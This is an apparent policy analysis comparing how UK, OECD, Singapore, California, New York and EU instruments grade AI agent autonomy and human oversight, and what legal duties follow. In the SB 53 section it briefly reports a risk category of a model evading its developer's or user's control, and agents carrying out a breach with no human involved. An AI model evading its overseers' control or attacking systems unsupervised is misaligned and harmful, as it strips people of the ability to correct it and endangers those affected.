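This scale is clearer than the DRCF's because every level concerns who controls the action. Unlike Chan and colleagues' definition of directness, it also distinguishes a coding agent that an engineer is watching and can stop (medium) from one that nobody will check for days (high). But it does not account for the possible consequences of an action, so a program that posts random jokes gets the same grade as one that pays a company's bills if both act without review.

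The paper separates autonomy from agency, which it associates with forming goals, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy. In PPC Land's account, a thermostat can run independently but cannot reason about goals. Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency for a similar reason.

So far, a fuller classification has only been proposed. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's website, suggests that future typologies could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact. According to PPC Land, the list in the paper itself also includes access to tools and the capacity to influence an environment.

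Two of these additions would be particularly useful. Scale of impact could distinguish software that sets rents for one building from software that sets them across a city, a distinction the three academic and industry frameworks handle poorly. Domain of operation would cover what people use the system for, which is the main criterion in the EU AI Act. However, someone would still have to define the levels and decide how to measure them.

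The official documents use "agentic AI" to mean different things. The OECD and the DRCF generally use it for systems made up of several agents, while Singapore's framework also includes systems with only one. A rule for "agentic AI" that adopted the OECD's usage could therefore cover a group of agents that schedule meetings but not a single coding agent with access to a bank's servers.

### Singapore's two scales

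Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to pursue a goal.

A coding agent that can read every file but change none has a small action-space, even if it decides for itself which files to read. Another agent might be able to change files and browse the web, but only by following a fixed procedure with approval at each step. The second agent has more power but less autonomy, so the two are hard to rank on a single scale running from "tool" to "autonomous actor".

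Autonomy in this framework still covers both how much the instructions leave open (underspecification) and how much a human is involved. The frameworks from Chan and colleagues and from Shavit and colleagues help separate these two dimensions. IMDA gives four levels of human involvement, based on Feng and colleagues' work: the human approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or observes.

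The framework then uses these properties to assess risk. Autonomy, task complexity and exposure to untrusted outside data affect the *likelihood* of a failure. The *impact* of a failure depends on factors such as the domain, access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and whether they are reversible.

Separating likelihood from impact avoids one problem with adding up grades. Suppose an autonomous scheduling agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, each costing $5 on average, while a closely supervised payment agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, each costing $2,000 on average. The expected loss per task is 50 cents for the scheduling agent and $20 for the payment agent, so the less autonomous agent carries 40 times the risk.

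But autonomy also affects impact, because an unsupervised agent can continue making a mistake for longer. If an agent wrongly changes 100 records an hour, a check after one hour will find 100 errors, while a check after a 60-hour weekend will find 6,000. An organisation that counted autonomy only toward likelihood would underestimate the impact in the second case.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can choose autonomy for each task instead of assigning one level to the whole agent. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic:

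| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

The same agent has high action autonomy in tier 1, low in tier 2 and no role in tier 3, so a single grade for the agent would be misleading. The approach is sensible, but it depends on putting each task in the right tier. IMDA reports that Dayos considers every tier 1 action reversible, but a password reset is only partly so. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an executive's password, an engineer can change it back, but any emails the impostor has already read are no longer confidential. A fortnightly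 audit would probably come too late to prevent this.

### The test systems on the three scales

| System | UK level | OECD action autonomy | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Tool | None | Small action-space, little autonomy, if it uses a generative model |
| Factory robot | No clear level | High, or medium if a worker watches and can stop it | Outside its focus on generative AI |
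| Rent-setting algorithm | Assistant if landlords review prices, operator if they accept them automatically | None with review, high with automatic acceptance | Outside its focus on generative AI |
| Coding agent | Operator, possibly collaborator | Low to high, depending on its settings | Large action-space, with autonomy that depends on its instructions and supervision |

The UK DRCF's paper covers more kinds of technology than Singapore's framework. Citing Chan and colleagues, the DRCF says that an agent need not use a language model, and that what matters is whether the technology can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. Rent-setting software that applies its own prices could count as an agent.

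### Whether any duty depends on the level

None of these levels triggers a legal duty. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The OECD's levels appear in a descriptive working paper. The DRCF states that its paper is not regulatory policy and that existing UK law still applies to agents.

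In the paper's example of a UK retailer's assistant, the law that applies depends mainly on what the assistant does and little on its level of autonomy. The assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and issues refunds within set limits. The financial regulator might become involved if it recommends store credit, and the communications regulator if it searches several websites for the customer. Consumer law applies if it affects someone's chance of a refund, and competition law if it colludes with a rival's pricing agent. Data protection law is a partial exception because it treats decisions differently if no human has a meaningful part in them.

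According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Competition and Markets Authority's position is that consumer law applies in the same way whether a human or an AI agent acts. Misleading a customer is therefore unlawful whether the system responsible is a "tool" or an "autonomous actor", and the company can be fined up to 10% of its global turnover.

MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that some companies have asked for outcome-based rules tied to levels of autonomy. A founder of Compostable AI also supported regulation "calibrated to an autonomy spectrum" in comments that the DRCF published.

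A rule about outcomes, such as a ban on misleading customers, does not need a scale of autonomy. A scale is more useful for deciding on precautions, such as how often staff should review an agent's work. If regulators adopt one for that purpose, the OECD's scale would be a better start than the DRCF's, because a company could show who has to approve an action more easily than it could show that its product lacks "initiative".

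*Mind The Gap* surveys 11 laws and policy documents from four continents and argues that they fail, for structural rather than accidental reasons, to address the design choices behind the harms agents cause. Its concern about safe harbours is a weak objection to the three scales as long as no exemption depends on them. The concern would matter if a regulator exempted every "assistant", because adding a nominal approval step could turn an "operator" into an "assistant".

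### Missing supervision in American state law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, includes the absence of human supervision in its definition of one kind of catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most computationally expensive AI models, will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

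- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), conduct falls in the second category only if it occurs with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The word "meaningful" stops a company from arguing that an employee who approved everything without reading it was supervising the model.

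On a plain reading, the condition also means that the second category does not cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal closely directs a model through every step. A human is supervising the model, and SB 53 does not specify that the supervisor must be trying to prevent harm. Yet the damage could be just as great as if the model had acted alone. The weapons category, by contrast, applies however closely a person directs the model.

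In the Hugging Face breach, no person came between the agents' decisions and the attack, so their conduct resembled the second category in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition requires far more harm than the breach is known to have caused. The rent-setting algorithm is further outside the definition, because it need not contain a frontier model and its alleged harm came from thousands of leases rather than a single incident.

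California's SB 53 assigns duties to companies based on training compute and revenue, not supervision. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, frontier developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

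The definition therefore specifies what a large developer should look for. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which would include a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. But a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duty under SB 53 to supervise the agent, even though the company often decides how much supervision the agent gets.

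SB 53 also mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI model, which a California Assembly committee analysis describes as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Like the similar OECD phrase, this wording creates no levels of autonomy and has no separate consequence.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same general idea. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. That wording could have covered a model that someone watched but did not stop. Under California's wording, meaningful oversight takes the conduct out of the second category, even if the overseer never intervenes. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act much closer to California's law.

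### Where self-driving law draws the line

The SAE driving automation scale is the obvious example of a graded scale that reached the law, but where lawmakers have used its levels, they have treated them as thresholds. California's vehicle regulations, for example, have defined autonomous vehicles as those at levels 3 to 5. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE levels.

Under the UK Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than a person, is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that steers itself while the driver watches the road does not qualify, however well it steers. This threshold falls roughly between levels 2 and 3 on the SAE scale.

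The government can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, so a car might qualify on motorways but not in city centres. The Act requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Some authorised features require a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can drive if necessary. While the feature is driving, that person is generally not criminally responsible for how the car drives, so they would not be guilty of speeding if the car broke the limit. The company responsible for the authorised vehicle must answer to the regulator instead. The user still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

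If the car asks the user to take over, it must give them time to respond. Once that time runs out, the user becomes responsible again, even if they ignored the request. The Act makes a second distinction between features that need a user-in-charge, someone on board who can take over, and features that don't. A licensed operator oversees journeys that need no user-in-charge. A six-level scale helped engineers discuss the technology, but legislators needed only to identify the points at which someone's responsibilities changed.

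Britain is still introducing the system. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the transport department had published guidance for self-driving pilot schemes by the end of April 2026.

Several features of driving make this kind of law possible. It is one task, and roads have fairly consistent signs and rules. A regulator can specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself and test the car in them. Regulators can also compare self-driving cars with human drivers by the number of accidents per million miles. Many failures have a tolerable fallback, such as stopping at the side of the road.

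A general office agent has none of these advantages to the same degree. It might book a flight and rank job applicants minutes later, and its owner can give it access to a new system just as quickly. No single human standard covers all these activities, and counting errors per task would treat a misspelt name and a deleted database as equal. The agent can stop, but it may leave a job half done.

The approach could still work for a narrow agent. A regulator could authorise one to pay invoices without supervision if it paid only approved suppliers, never exceeded £5,000 and made fewer errors than competent bookkeepers. The agent's provider could accept responsibility for payments within those limits, and the business using it would become responsible again if the business removed the limits. The main difficulty would be deciding whether an agent that also reads supplier emails is still doing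 the task the regulator tested.

### Solely automated decisions

European data protection law already regulated decisions made without human involvement before language-model agents came into use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

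Organisations can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The small firm whose assistant ranks 80 job applicants and rejects 75 without review is making solely automated decisions. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant decision. A firm doing this today would have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the AI Act's rules for high-risk hiring systems do not apply yet.

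The firm cannot avoid this by having the owner click "approve" on a list of 75 names. European data protection authorities have said that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Article 22 is still a yes-or-no test, so a decision falls outside it whether the reviewer genuinely considers each application for two minutes or for an hour.

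In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the test harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply to the agency even if a human at the lender is involved in the decision. The AI Act similarly considers whether a system materially influences a decision.

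Article 22 applies only to decisions about individuals, so it would not cover a coding agent that deletes a company's server. It usually does not cover rent-setting software either, if the price depends on the apartment and the local market rather than on information about the tenant.

Agents also make it harder to identify which decisions need a human. One problem is what the DRCF calls "action bundling", where an agent rapidly combines steps that a person would normally take separately. A shopping agent might collect personal data, choose a product, accept the terms, pay and share data with a delivery company before its user notices any of these steps. Only some of them may be significant, so a log of only the final purchase would not show where the company needed to involve a human.

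In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published a 71-page guide to applying the GDPR to agents. The guide does not create a separate legal category for them. According to PPC Land, it warns about "BYOAgentic", in which employees use no-code tools to set up agents outside the company's formal controls. For example, a recruiter could build a hiring agent without telling the company's lawyers, and the company could then be making solely automated decisions without knowing it. Keeping a list of the agents that employees use is therefore at least as important as grading them.

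The UK changed its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act permits more automation for decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, such as health records, but keeps safeguards including the right to human intervention. Reed Smith reports that on 31 March 2026 the data protection regulator began consulting on draft guidance about automated decisions.

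The UK's data law and California's SB 53 both include a test of whether human involvement was "meaningful", the former for decisions such as rejecting a loan and the latter for disasters. Human involvement can be more or less meaningful, but both rules require a yes-or-no answer. A regulator could make the term more precise by requiring evidence that reviewers have enough time and information, and that they catch errors planted to test them.

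### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Dimension used | Binary or graded | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, DRCF paper | Autonomy, combined with initiative, memory and tool use | Graded: five levels | None; existing law applies at every level |
| OECD paper | Human control over actions | Graded: four levels | None |
| Singapore, IMDA framework | Action-space and autonomy | Graded | Voluntary advice on permissions and oversight |
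| California, SB 53 | Absence of meaningful supervision | Binary | Helps define the risks that large developers must address |
| New York, RAISE Act | Absence of meaningful supervision | Binary | Similar to California |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Control by equipment, with nobody monitoring | Binary, with a second line for vehicles that need no user-in-charge | Moves responsibility for driving away from the user |
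| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Binary | Restricts the decisions and requires safeguards |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Absence of meaningful human involvement in significant decisions | Binary | Requires safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Spain, data protection guide | The GDPR's existing tests | No separate scale for legal duties | Guidance on complying with the GDPR |
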